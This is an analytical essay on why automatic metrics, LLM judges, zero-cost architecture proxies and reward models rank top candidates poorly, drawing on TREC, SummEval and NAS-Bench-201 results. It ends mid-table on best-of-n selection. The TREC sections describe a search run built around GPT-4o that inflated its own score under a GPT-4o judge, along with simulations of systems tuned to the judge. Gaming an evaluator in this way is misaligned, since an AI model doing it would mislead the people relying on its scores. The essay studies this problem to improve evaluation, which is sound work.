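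The evidence is still thin. SummEval has 120 pairs of systems, so the closest fifth contains only 24, and a tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, the true tau could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.44. The human scores are also noisy. When Deutsch and colleagues redrew the sample of 100 judged articles and ranked the systems again, the human rankings from two draws had a tau of only about 0.80 to 0.85, which means that roughly one pair in eleven changed order.

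Scoring systems on the full test set, as in step 1, removes a different source of noise. It cut the variance of the metric scores by about 99%, but the confidence intervals for the metrics' correlations shrank by an average of 51% on SummEval and only 16% on the other data set, partly because the human scores were as noisy as before. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more consistent human judgements, focused on pairs of similar systems.

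They also point out that the progress measured by ROUGE was real. When two systems differed by 5 to 10 points, people nearly always preferred the one with the higher score. If researchers keep adopting changes that add half a point, many of those changes will do nothing, but systems should still improve on average.

### Stories and changes of style

Two studies of other kinds of writing also recomputed correlations for the best systems, and neither found a simple decline. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) compared 72 automatic metrics with human ratings of stories that ten systems had written from the same 96 prompts. Three people rated each story on six criteria, including coherence, surprise and relevance to the prompt.

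As Chhun and colleagues reduced the number of systems from ten to four, the correlations for four of the six criteria fell and then recovered, while the correlation for relevance rose. They suggest that metrics work poorly on systems of widely varying quality unless there are many systems, and that the correlation recovers once the remaining systems are few and similar.

Range restriction and chance are a simpler explanation. Dropping the two worst systems roughly halves the spread in quality, as measured by the published ratings averaged over the six criteria. That alone would lower a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.73. Cutting from six systems to four narrows the spread very little, so there is no reason to expect the correlation to fall much further.

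The recovery may appear because the researchers plotted absolute correlations, which ignore the sign. A correlation that fell through zero and became strongly negative would look like a dip and a recovery. Absolute correlations also tend to rise by chance as the number of systems falls. A metric unrelated to quality has an average absolute correlation of 0.27 over ten systems and 0.50 over four.

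Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, studied systems that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones, or the reverse. They had two people rate each of 640 outputs from eight systems. They then computed correlations over the individual sentences of the best systems, starting with all eight and narrowing to the top three, and did the same for the worst.

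For style strength (how well the output fits the requested style), the correlation fell among both the best and the worst systems, as would be expected if similar systems are hard to tell apart whether they are good or bad. For content preservation (how well the output keeps the original meaning), the correlation fell among the best systems but held steady among the worst. Lai and colleagues conclude that good systems are harder to evaluate.

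The spread of system averages does not explain this asymmetry. The five best systems had average content ratings between 0.33 and 0.54 (in standard deviations), and the three worst were even closer together, between −0.75 and −0.66. But the correlations were calculated across individual sentences, not system averages. A weak system may garble one sentence and copy the next correctly, while a strong one keeps the meaning of nearly all of them. If so, the weak systems' sentences varied more in quality, which made them easier to rank. Without the spread of sentence ratings in each group, one cannot tell whether this explains the asymmetry or the metrics really are less accurate for the best systems. Fomicheva and Specia had found the opposite pattern for single translated sentences, where metrics agreed with people more on good translations than on bad ones.

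### Language models as judges of summaries

Researchers now routinely use language models to grade summaries, so these results for ROUGE and BERTScore are mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperformed the usual metrics on SummEval but had trouble comparing systems of similar quality.

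Shen and colleagues also correlated the model's scores with human scores within each system's 100 summaries. The correlation tended to be lower for better systems, which they took as a sign that language models become less reliable as summaries improve. But a better system's ratings probably bunch near the top of the five-point scale, so range restriction could also explain the decline.

*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), citing earlier work, says that language-model evaluation can tell good summaries from bad ones but cannot find the best of the good ones. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider literature and found that language-model judges mostly beat older metrics, but by amounts that varied with the task and data.

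Newer models used as judges agree with people about large differences in summary quality. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five data sets. Human annotators ranked the human-written summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. When the same five models judged the summaries, excluding their own, they did so 70% to 95% of the time. The ranking of the models changed from one data set to another under both human and model judges. Agreement on the wide gap between people and models is weak evidence that the judges can rank the models.

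Some evidence suggests that LLM judges recognise flaws more readily than merit. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, examined the internal activity of two mid-sized open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, while they graded SummEval summaries. They looked for features (patterns of activity) that occurred more often with summaries that experts had rated high or low. Features linked to low ratings outnumbered those linked to high ratings in seven of eight comparisons. For factual consistency in Gemma 3, the counts were 66 and 21. A judge with this imbalance might be better at screening out bad summaries than at ranking good ones, though Haldar and colleagues did not test that.

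The two models' scores agreed moderately with the experts' on coherence, consistency and relevance (0.48 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but were worse than chance on fluency. The instructions may partly explain this, because they required summaries to have no formatting problems and every SummEval summary is in lower case. This measure of agreement also falls when a judge marks everything too low, so a negative value does not prove that the judge ranked the summaries backwards. Simple statistical models that Haldar and colleagues trained on the internal features reached 0.56 and 0.60 on fluency. Some of that gain might come from recognising particular articles or systems, because the same ones appeared in both training and test data.

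Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, measured how judges behave on close pairs, using school texts and student essays instead of summaries. They showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, and for 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B did so for only 9% of the closest pairs, but the overall ranking built from its verdicts correlated with the human ranking almost as strongly as GPT-5.4-nano's (0.68 and 0.69).

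Brocai and Becker argue that evaluators worry too much about close pairs, because swapping two neighbours barely changes a ranking of 200 texts, whereas misjudging a distant pair can distort it badly. This is right for someone who needs the whole ranking, but for someone choosing between the top two systems, only the close pair matters. They accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and the leading systems become more similar in quality.

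Judges also differ in how closely their rankings match people's. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five language models compare the answers of nine general-purpose systems, then checked the resulting rankings against human votes. Two judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as people did (a tau of 0.889), two ordered 30 that way, and the last only 21. Nine systems were too few to show whether a judge's errors were random or came from a consistent bias.

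None of these studies repeats the close-pair calculation for language models judging summaries, but the formula gives a rough estimate. A judge with an overall tau of 0.889 should put about 75% of the closest fifth of pairs in the right order. That would be much better than the 54% ROUGE achieved on SummEval, but the judge would still get about a quarter of these pairs wrong.

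## Language models as judges of search results

Search researchers have tested whether a language model can replace the human judges in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), one of their field's main contests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run TREC for more than thirty years. Each team receives the same queries and document collection, and submits a "run", a ranked list of results for every query.

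No one could read a whole collection for each query, so the organisers pool the top few documents from every run, and human assessors grade only those. In the 2025 contest on writing reports, for example, the organisers pooled the top three documents from each retrieval run with up to three cited in each report sentence (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026). A common grading scale runs from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

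The grades then give each run a score, usually nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). If the result in position i has grade g, a run earns

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

for its first k results, and dividing by the highest total that any ordering could earn gives a score between 0 and 1. A list with grades 3, 0 and 2 earns 4.0, the best order of the same three documents earns 4.26, and nDCG is 0.94. Averaging over queries gives the run's final score.

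### How UMBRELA came to supply the grades

Assessors are expensive; TREC, for instance, has employed retired intelligence analysts. A team at Microsoft's search engine Bing reported that a language model could grade documents as accurately as people, but released no software. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues rebuilt the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *UMBRELA* (2024). In the prompt, they describe the four grades and ask the model to consider what the searcher wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is.

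On passages from five earlier TREC contests, UMBRELA's grades agreed only moderately with the assessors', with a Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance). GPT-4o gave the same grade as the assessors to about 75% of the passages they had marked irrelevant, but to only 30% of the "highly relevant" ones and 45% of the "perfectly relevant" ones. The two sets of grades still ranked the competing systems almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94. Errors in single grades mostly cancel in an average over many passages, as errors in single sentence ratings do at WMT, but only if the errors are unrelated to which system retrieved the passage.

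The 2024 contest on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents it has retrieved, provided a new test of UMBRELA. Teams searched for passages on 301 new queries, which GPT-4o could not have seen in training. Assessors graded passages for 27 of these queries without any help. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) also lists two ways NIST tried to combine assessors with the model. In the first, NIST hid the passages that UMBRELA had marked irrelevant. In the second, it also showed assessors UMBRELA's grades for the remaining passages.

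Upadhyay's team found a tau of 0.89 between the fully automatic and fully manual rankings. Adding people to the automatic process did not improve the agreement. The team concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace manual ones for measuring how well whole runs perform. This was attractive because UMBRELA could grade passages for all 301 queries.

### The top of the 2024 ranking

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) recomputed tau for the systems that had scored best under the human assessments. The share of system pairs that the LLM and human assessments rank in opposite orders is (1 − tau)/2.

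| Systems compared | Tau | Swapped pairs | Tau expected from narrower spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 5.5% | – |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 7.5% | 0.85 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24.5% | 0.75 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 22% | 0.73 |

The system that ranked first under UMBRELA would have ranked fifth under the assessors' grades, and the assessors' top system ranked sixth under UMBRELA. Clarke and Dietz argue that this makes automatic grades unreliable for comparing a new system with the best existing ones, which is the comparison that matters most in research. Other papers, including *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), now cite the figure of 0.51 to make the same point.

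The last column of the table shows what an unchanged judge would produce if the systems' quality followed a bell curve. The narrower spread in quality fully explains the small drop among the top 60 systems, but less than half of the drop among the top 20. Chance could account for most of the rest. With 20 systems, an observed tau of 0.51 is compatible with true values from about 0.23 to 0.71, and with 15 systems, 0.56 is compatible with 0.24 to 0.77. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the systems as independent. NIST's list of submissions, *trec2024 rag retrieval*, includes ten runs from the University of Waterloo, several of which combine or reorder the others.

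### The run that fell from fifth to 28th

One of the Waterloo runs, uwc1, came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th with the assessors. Clarke, Huo and Arabzadeh, in *Monster Ranking*, describe how they built it:

1. They ran each query through several search methods, both as written and with a short answer from GPT-4o attached, which produced 15 ranked lists.
2. They pooled the top 20 passages from each list and had GPT-4o grade them on a four-point scale.
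3. GPT-4o compared the passages with the top grade in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. If its verdicts conflicted, the longer passage won.
4. They sorted the passages by these verdicts and grades, and used the 15 original lists to break any remaining ties.

This took 12 minutes and cost about a dollar per query. The method is very close to UMBRELA's, with a different prompt but the same model. Passages that GPT-4o overrated therefore rose to the top of the run and then received high grades from GPT-4o again.

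A narrow spread in quality cannot explain a gap as large as the one between fifth and 28th place, because it mainly changes the order of systems with similar scores. If quality follows a bell curve, those two places among 75 systems are about 1.2 standard deviations apart, seven times the typical scatter between automatic and manual scores that year. The formula for range restriction assumes that a proxy's errors are unrelated to its scores, but uwc1 had accumulated errors that raised its own score. Grading more queries or adding weaker systems to the comparison would not remove those errors.

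The low tau among the top 20 did not come from uwc1 either, because Clarke and Dietz defined the top by the assessors' scores, which left uwc1 out. An evaluator with only UMBRELA's grades would have ranked it near the top.

Clarke and Dietz say that the team deliberately designed the run to subvert automatic evaluation, while Clarke and colleagues describe it as an attempt to produce the best possible ranking at any cost, for use in testing cheaper systems. The second account is more troubling for automatic evaluation because, if it is right, a team could inflate its score just by trying hard to produce a good ranking.

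Using GPT-4o as a ranker can improve search results. For another run, uwc2, the Waterloo team had GPT-4o grade the top 25 passages of the organisers' baseline and reordered them by grade. This raised the baseline from ninth to fourth place in the assessors' ranking and from seventh to third in UMBRELA's.

### If every system used the judge

Clarke and Dietz then simulated a contest in which every team adopts UMBRELA. They reordered each submitted run by UMBRELA's grades and scored the reordered runs with both UMBRELA's grades and the human grades.

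The reordering consistently improved the runs as judged by humans, but UMBRELA was no longer a reliable measure of them. Twelve systems now had automatic nDCG scores above 0.95, while their manual scores were between 0.68 and 0.72. Some of that inflation is inevitable, because sorting results by a set of grades gives them the highest nDCG possible under those grades. A run then scores below 1 only if it is missing some of the good passages.

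Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, 0.44 among the top 20 and 0.38 among the top 10. It was −0.40 among the top five, with seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. The top-five figure is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of five systems would disagree at least that much about one time in four. Part of the overall decline comes from narrower spread, because sorting every run by the same grades makes the runs more alike. The simulation therefore combines circularity with narrower spread, and only the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is clearly due to circularity. Translation systems tuned on COMET had the same problem, in that their quality did improve but their scores improved more.

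*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) repeated the demonstration on the same data but noted that UMBRELA's scores remain valid for systems that do not use such a judge internally. That condition is becoming harder to meet. Clarke and Dietz quote the NIST researcher Ian Soboroff's view that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both require predicting relevance. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) applies this idea by testing programs built to reorder search results as judges and comparing them with UMBRELA.

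*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) compared language-model judges with human assessments and found that the judges were biased towards rankers that also use language models. Ordinary progress in search could therefore weaken the link between automatic and human scores, even if no team copies the judge.

### Would another human do better?

Human assessors also disagree with each other, so some of the disagreement with UMBRELA would occur with a second human assessor. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal documents, ranked 15 systems using grades from several people and several language models. One person's grades moved the third-place system down to ninth. The rankings from language models had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking, on a measure that counts relevant documents among the first ten results. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because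 that person had skipped 99 of the documents in the reference set.

The pattern of disagreement matters more than the amount. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier research on human assessors, in which comparisons between systems often came out the same even when individual grades differed, but systematic errors could change the ranking even when most grades agreed. A single model applies the same quirks to every query, whereas a panel of people has many different ones. A developer can also build a model's quirks into a search engine much more easily than people's.

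Another reply is that the best systems may be too similar for anyone to rank. The comparison uses 27 queries and has no error bars, and Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the differences could be noise. This weakens their evidence against UMBRELA, but it doesn't make the automatic ranking of those systems more useful.

*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) compared statistical significance under human and GPT-4 grades for the TREC contests of 2019 to 2023. Of the pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human grades, 36% to 72% did under GPT-4's grades, depending on the year and the measure, even with equal numbers of queries. Otero and colleagues call these false positives and consider the rate far too high.

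The name is too harsh, because the human and automatic grades covered different queries. Suppose one system really is better, by an amount that a test on 50 queries detects half the time. The test will miss the difference in half of such cases when it uses human grades, and in half of those it will detect the difference when it uses a perfect judge's grades on new queries. A rate near 50% could therefore arise even if GPT-4 made no grading errors. A second set of human grades, on new queries, would have shown how much of the rate was due to GPT-4.

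Otero and colleagues also used a version of tau that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. With nDCG, this version was 0.01 to 0.08 lower than ordinary tau, a much smaller decline than in 2024. The 2025 study *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* reports that, in a collection of conversational searches, a language model's grades put the ten best systems in the same order as human grades did.

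### TREC 2025

The 2025 contest produced better data on the same question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives both manual and automatic scores for 46 retrieval runs on the same 22 queries. Each query was now a description of two or three sentences. Several models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3, supplied the automatic grades, which had previously come from GPT-4o alone.

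Using nDCG over the first 30 results, tau was about 0.92 for all the runs, 0.81 for the top 20 and 0.51 for the top 10. Although the last figure looks as bad as the one from 2024, some of the drop would be expected even if the judge was as accurate at the top as elsewhere. Across the whole field, the difference between a run's manual and automatic scores had a standard deviation of about 0.013. Given the gaps between the systems' published scores, that much scatter implies a tau of about 0.80 for the top 20 and 0.63 for the top 10. The observed 0.51 means that 11 of the 45 pairs were swapped, when about eight would be expected.

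The narrow spread of scores and a little chance are therefore enough to explain the 2025 result. All 11 swaps involved systems less than 0.018 apart on the manual score. The runs in sixth to ninth place were within 0.0024 of each other, and a change of 0.06 in one run's score on a single query would have reordered them. Both methods had the same ten systems in the top ten and the same two in front, and no run moved by more than six places.

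This also casts doubt on how badly UMBRELA ranked the top runs in 2024. If scores had followed a bell curve, the expected tau for the best ten runs of 2025 would have been 0.80. The actual gaps between their scores imply a tau of only 0.63, because the leading systems were so close together. If the leaders of 2024 were similarly close, their narrow spread would explain most of that year's fall in tau too. The strongest evidence against UMBRELA would then be uwc1 rather than the tau of 0.51.

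Automatic grades of individual documents were still unreliable in 2025. In a new task, teams submitted their own automatic relevance grades, and the best submissions matched the assessors' grades on only 30% to 34% of documents. Automatic scoring was also less dependable for generated answers than for retrieved passages. When language models did all the work of grading the documents, extracting the key facts and checking each answer for them, the scores for the most important facts agreed less with fully manual scores than when people did some of it. Upadhyay and colleagues still consider the automatic grades a reliable substitute for manual ones in comparisons of whole retrieval runs.

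Their data support that for the systems entered in 2025, except where two systems are nearly tied, but not for systems that developers build around the judge. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes a possible example, an entry that reorders passages with several language-model prompts, one of which calls the model "a strict TREC UMBRELA listwise reranker". Human assessors would need to check whether this improved the results or only the score, since UMBRELA would probably score them highly either way.

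## Cheap predictors of neural network accuracy

Translation and search contests rarely have more than a few dozen entrants, so a weak correlation among the best of them is hard to interpret. Research on neural network design has much better data, because several benchmarks list the trained accuracy of every design in a large collection. Researchers therefore know the target even for candidates that a proxy would have rejected.

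Neural architecture search is the automatic search for a network design that performs well on a given task. The design specifies the network's operations and how they connect, while training adjusts its numerical weights. Training one network can take hours or days. A zero-cost proxy scores the design before any training, using one small batch of data or none. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) calculated 13 such proxies on 28 tasks, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per score.

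The benchmark *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers 15,625 designs. Each design stacks copies of a small module with six internal connections, and each connection performs one of five operations (5⁶ = 15,625). The benchmark gives every design's accuracy on three labelled image sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120.

### How synflow scores an untrained network

Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, took several proxies from research on pruning, which means deleting a network's least useful weights. One of these, synflow, needs no images at all:

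1. Give every weight a random starting value and remove any minus signs.
2. Feed in an input made up entirely of ones, and add up the network's outputs to get a total, R.
3. For each weight, find the gradient (how fast R changes as that weight changes) and multiply it by the weight.
4. Add up the results for all the weights.

$$S = \sum_i \theta_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta_i}$$

A network with one input, two middle units and one output has two paths through it. If the weights are 0.5 and 1 on the first path and 0.2 and 2 on the second, the paths contribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so their sum, R, is 0.9. Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives the contribution of the paths that run through it, which is 0.5 for each weight on the first path and 0.4 for each on the second. The Synflow score is the sum over all four weights, 1.8. A third middle unit would add another path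 and raise the score, whatever its weights, so Synflow tends to be higher for larger networks.

Other proxies use real images. Grad_norm adds up the sizes of the gradients after one batch, fisher combines gradients with the network's internal signals, and jacob_cov measures how differently the untrained network responds to different images. *Neural Architecture Search via Two Constant Shared Weights Initialisations* (Gracheva, 2023) proposed epsilon, which sets all the weights to one constant, then to another, and measures how much the outputs change.

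### The fall in the top tenth

Abdelfattah and colleagues computed Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks, over all the designs and again over the most accurate tenth, so they selected on the target. Gracheva did the same for epsilon. Each cell below gives the figures for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, in that order.

| Proxy | All designs | Top tenth, expected | Top tenth, observed |
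|---|---|---|---|
| epsilon | 0.87, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.55, 0.61, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.59, 0.53 |
| synflow | 0.74, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.40 | 0.18, 0.42, 0.55 |
| jacob_cov | 0.73, 0.71, 0.71 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.05 |
| grad_norm | 0.58, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.26, 0.30, 0.26 | −0.38, −0.09, 0.13 |
| fisher | 0.36, 0.39, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.16, 0.13 | −0.38, −0.16, 0.02 |

The expected values come from the range-restriction formula, with proxy and accuracy both rescaled to follow a bell curve. The rescaling leaves Spearman's rho unchanged because it keeps the designs in the same order.

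Epsilon's correlation falls by almost exactly the expected amount on all three image sets. Synflow's falls more than expected on CIFAR-10 and less than expected on ImageNet16-120, but is about right on average. The other three do worse than expected on every set, and two of their correlations become negative on CIFAR-10. Chance cannot explain these reversals. The top tenth contains about 1,560 designs, and although many designs in the benchmark are duplicates, even 650 distinct ones would give a standard error of only about 0.04. A correlation of −0.38 is more than nine standard errors below zero.

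The expected values do depend on the rescaling. Real accuracies are very lopsided. On CIFAR-100 the average design reaches 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and the best reaches 73.5%. The best is therefore about one standard deviation above the average, whereas the best of 15,625 designs on a bell curve would be almost four above, so the leading designs are close together in accuracy. If a proxy's errors are the same size in accuracy points at every level, its correlation in the top tenth should be well below the values in the table, and jacob_cov's results may not need any further explanation. The negative correlations still need one, because a narrower spread of accuracy never changes a correlation's sign.

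The same failure is clearer when designs are selected by proxy score instead. Abdelfattah and colleagues counted how many of the 64 designs with the highest score on each proxy were among the most accurate 5%. A random choice of 64 would include about three. If grad_norm's overall relation to accuracy on CIFAR-10 also held among its highest scores, about 36 of its top 64 should be in that group, but none were. For synflow, the expected number was about 52 and the count was 44, although Gracheva got only 29 from the same data.

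Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, also found that most proxies correlated much less well with accuracy among the top 5% of designs. They called this a fundamental drawback of all existing proxies, which is too sweeping, because even a sound proxy's correlation would fall within that group. Grad_norm and fisher do have a real fault in ranking the top designs, and the cause may be a consistent bias that matters little when designs differ greatly. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, grad_norm correlates at −0.26 with the number of skip connections (links that pass data on unchanged), while accuracy correlates with it at only −0.06. A penalty for skip connections could make the proxy misorder good designs while still spotting terrible ones, though nobody has shown that this happens.

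Gracheva developed epsilon on NAS-Bench-201, so its good results also warrant some caution. On NAS-Bench-101, a separate collection of 423,624 designs, its correlation fell from 0.62 overall to 0.12 in the top tenth, where the formula predicts about 0.29.

### Noise between training runs

Training starts from random weights, so the same design reaches a slightly different accuracy each time. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) describes training 32 designs twice. Accuracy changed by 0.13 percentage points on average, but the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.48 because the designs were so close in accuracy. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (2022) covers networks that outline organs and other structures in medical scans. Among the top 20% of these networks, the rank correlation between two runs was below 0.1. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*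 (2020) reports that the noise tends to be smaller for the best designs, but that one run each is still not enough to rank them reliably.

This noise limits how strongly any proxy can correlate with measured accuracy. On average, that correlation cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two separate measurements. When two runs correlate at 0.1, even a proxy that captured a design's true quality perfectly would reach only about 0.32.

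On NAS-Bench-201 the limit must be higher, because epsilon's correlation reached 0.59 in the top tenth for CIFAR-100. This means repeated measurements there must correlate at roughly 0.35 or more. Noise only pulls correlations towards zero, so it cannot explain the negative correlations for grad_norm and fisher.

The benchmark's accuracies also depend on its training settings, which are the same for every design. *Principled Architecture-aware Scaling of Hyperparameters* (2024) describes a method that adapts the settings to each design, which improved accuracy and changed the ranking of designs more than retraining from a new random start did. The benchmark's best design is therefore the best under one set of training settings, and a proxy that ranks a different design first might sometimes be correct under other settings.

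### Proxies that mostly measure size

On CIFAR-10, the number of parameters (weights) in a network predicts its accuracy almost as well as synflow does. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) gives Spearman correlations of 0.713 for parameter count and 0.724 for synflow. *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes synflow as acting somewhat like "a soft parameter counter."

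Neither score uses the images, so each ranks the designs the same way for every task. The blog's experiments included a version of CIFAR-100 with the images projected onto a sphere. Synflow's correlation with accuracy was 0.79 on the ordinary images and 0.18 on the projected ones, while the weight count's correlation fell from 0.73 to zero.

Size is still partly a sign of quality. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that synflow has a correlation of 0.57 with the number of active operations in the module, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 has a correlation of 0.35. They corrected the excess by dividing each score by the number of operations plus a constant. When they chose the constant so that synflow correlated with size as strongly as accuracy does, synflow's correlation with accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.71. When they removed the correlation with size altogether, synflow's correlation with accuracy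 fell to 0.64.

Li and colleagues found that the number of weights also became much less correlated with accuracy as they restricted the comparison to more accurate networks. One likely reason is that extra operations greatly help a design that has very few, but the best designs already have plenty.

### What a wrong pick costs

Someone who needs one good network may care less about correlation than about the accuracy lost by training the design the proxy scores highest instead of the best one available. Gracheva drew 1,000 designs at random, picked the one with the highest score, and repeated this 500 times. The table gives the average loss in percentage points. Naswot is closely related to jacob_cov.

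| Chosen by | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|
| epsilon | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| naswot | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| synflow | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| grad_norm | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| fisher | 9.2 | 17.0 |
| Random choice | 11.2 | 12.9 |

On ImageNet16-120, grad_norm has a correlation of 0.58 with accuracy across all the designs, yet using it to pick designs was hardly better than picking at random. Fisher also has a positive overall correlation, but using it was worse than picking at random.

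The correlation within the top tenth would not have predicted all of these results either. On ImageNet16-120, that correlation was 0.55 for synflow and 0.05 for jacob_cov, but synflow's picks lost twice as much accuracy as naswot's. The top tenth is chosen by accuracy, so it leaves out every bad design that a proxy scores highly, just as the best search systems by human grades left out the run tuned to UMBRELA. Those bad designs matter most when someone trains only the design with the highest proxy score.

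When Li and colleagues used each proxy to select a design from the whole benchmark, the one selected by synflow reached 62.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 11.3 points below the best design and about level with a random one. The design selected by weight count was only 2.4 points below the best. Selecting from more designs should give a better result if the proxy is sound, but synflow had done much better with only 1,000 designs. The two studies may have calculated synflow differently, or the very highest synflow scores may belong to unusual designs that a smaller sample seldom includes.

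Training several of the top scorers greatly reduces this risk. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that random search had to train more than 1,000 designs to find one with 73% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while working down synflow's ranking of the whole benchmark took only 14. In a collection of speech-recognition networks, synflow could not order the best designs, and its correlation in the top tenth was 0.03. Ranking 2,000 designs first still removed enough bad ones to cut the number of training runs needed to reach a set error rate from 560 to 92.

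Abdelfattah and colleagues also used synflow scores as rewards to prepare a reinforcement-learning program that proposes designs. After 3,000 scores, the program had to train 64 designs to reach 73% accuracy, but after 15,000 it had to train 137. They suggest that it had begun to fit synflow instead of accuracy, which is the same problem that arises when translation systems are tuned to a metric.

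### Predictors trained to find the best designs

Another approach is to train a small number of designs fully and fit a statistical model that predicts the accuracy of the rest. Zero-cost proxies are good inputs for this model. With 100 trained designs from NAS-Bench-201, Krishnakumar and colleagues raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.64 to 0.91 by adding all 13 proxies to a description of each design. If the relation between predicted and actual accuracy is the same at every level of accuracy, the correlation in the top tenth of designs should roughly double, from about 0.30 to 0.63.

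Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, tried to improve the top of the ranking directly. They varied the loss function, the measure of error that a model learns to reduce. The usual choice, mean squared error, treats a mistake about a poor design as seriously as one about an excellent design. Ranking losses penalise wrong orderings instead, and weighted losses give the most accurate designs more influence. These are the results for one predictor, PINAT, trained on 1% of NAS-Bench-201:

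| Loss function | Tau over all designs | Share of the true top 0.5% found | Best true rank among ten picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.62 | 9% | 147 |
| Hinge ranking (pairs) | 0.67 | 29% | 8 |
| ListMLE (whole list) | 0.68 | 24% | 22 |
| WARP (weighted pairs) | 0.65 | 39% | 4 |

ListMLE had the highest overall tau, but the best of its ten picks ranked about 22nd in the benchmark on average, while the best of WARP's ranked about fourth. Weighting improved the top of the ranking and made the lower part slightly worse. Someone choosing a loss function by overall tau would have missed the improvement at the top.

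The gain was not reliable, however. With a simpler predictor, the best of WARP's ten picks ranked 113th, compared with 24th for hinge ranking. Weighted losses also did poorly with very little training data, when the best designs in the sample may be mediocre in the full collection. Under losses that treat all designs alike, more training data improved the overall ranking but sometimes made the top picks worse.

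Researchers still often report overall tau for new proxies. *InTrain* (2026) introduces one with a tau of about 0.67 on all three image sets, roughly what epsilon achieved in 2023. AZ-NAS, an older combination of several proxies, has a higher tau on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But when both were used to search for networks of three sizes to classify the full ImageNet pictures, InTrain's networks were 0.3, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points more accurate than AZ-NAS's. The proxy with the lower tau therefore found networks that were at least as accurate, although gaps this small could come from the random starting weights.

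## Reward models choosing the best of many answers

A benchmark of network designs has a fixed number of candidates, but a language model can write as many answers to a prompt as its users will pay for. With a cheap score, they can select among those answers as harshly as they like. The usual score comes from a reward model, a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. They collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then adjust the model until differences between its scores predict those preferences. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is

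$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

where s is the score. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.

In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to write high-scoring answers. Best-of-n is easier to analyse because the answers come from an unchanged model and n sets the strength of the selection.

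### What a larger n gains

If scores and quality are jointly normal and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean, the expected quality of the highest-scoring answer is its expected score times r, the correlation between score and quality.

| Answers generated (n) | Expected top score | Expected quality if r = 0.9 | Expected quality if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
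| 16 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 0.88 |
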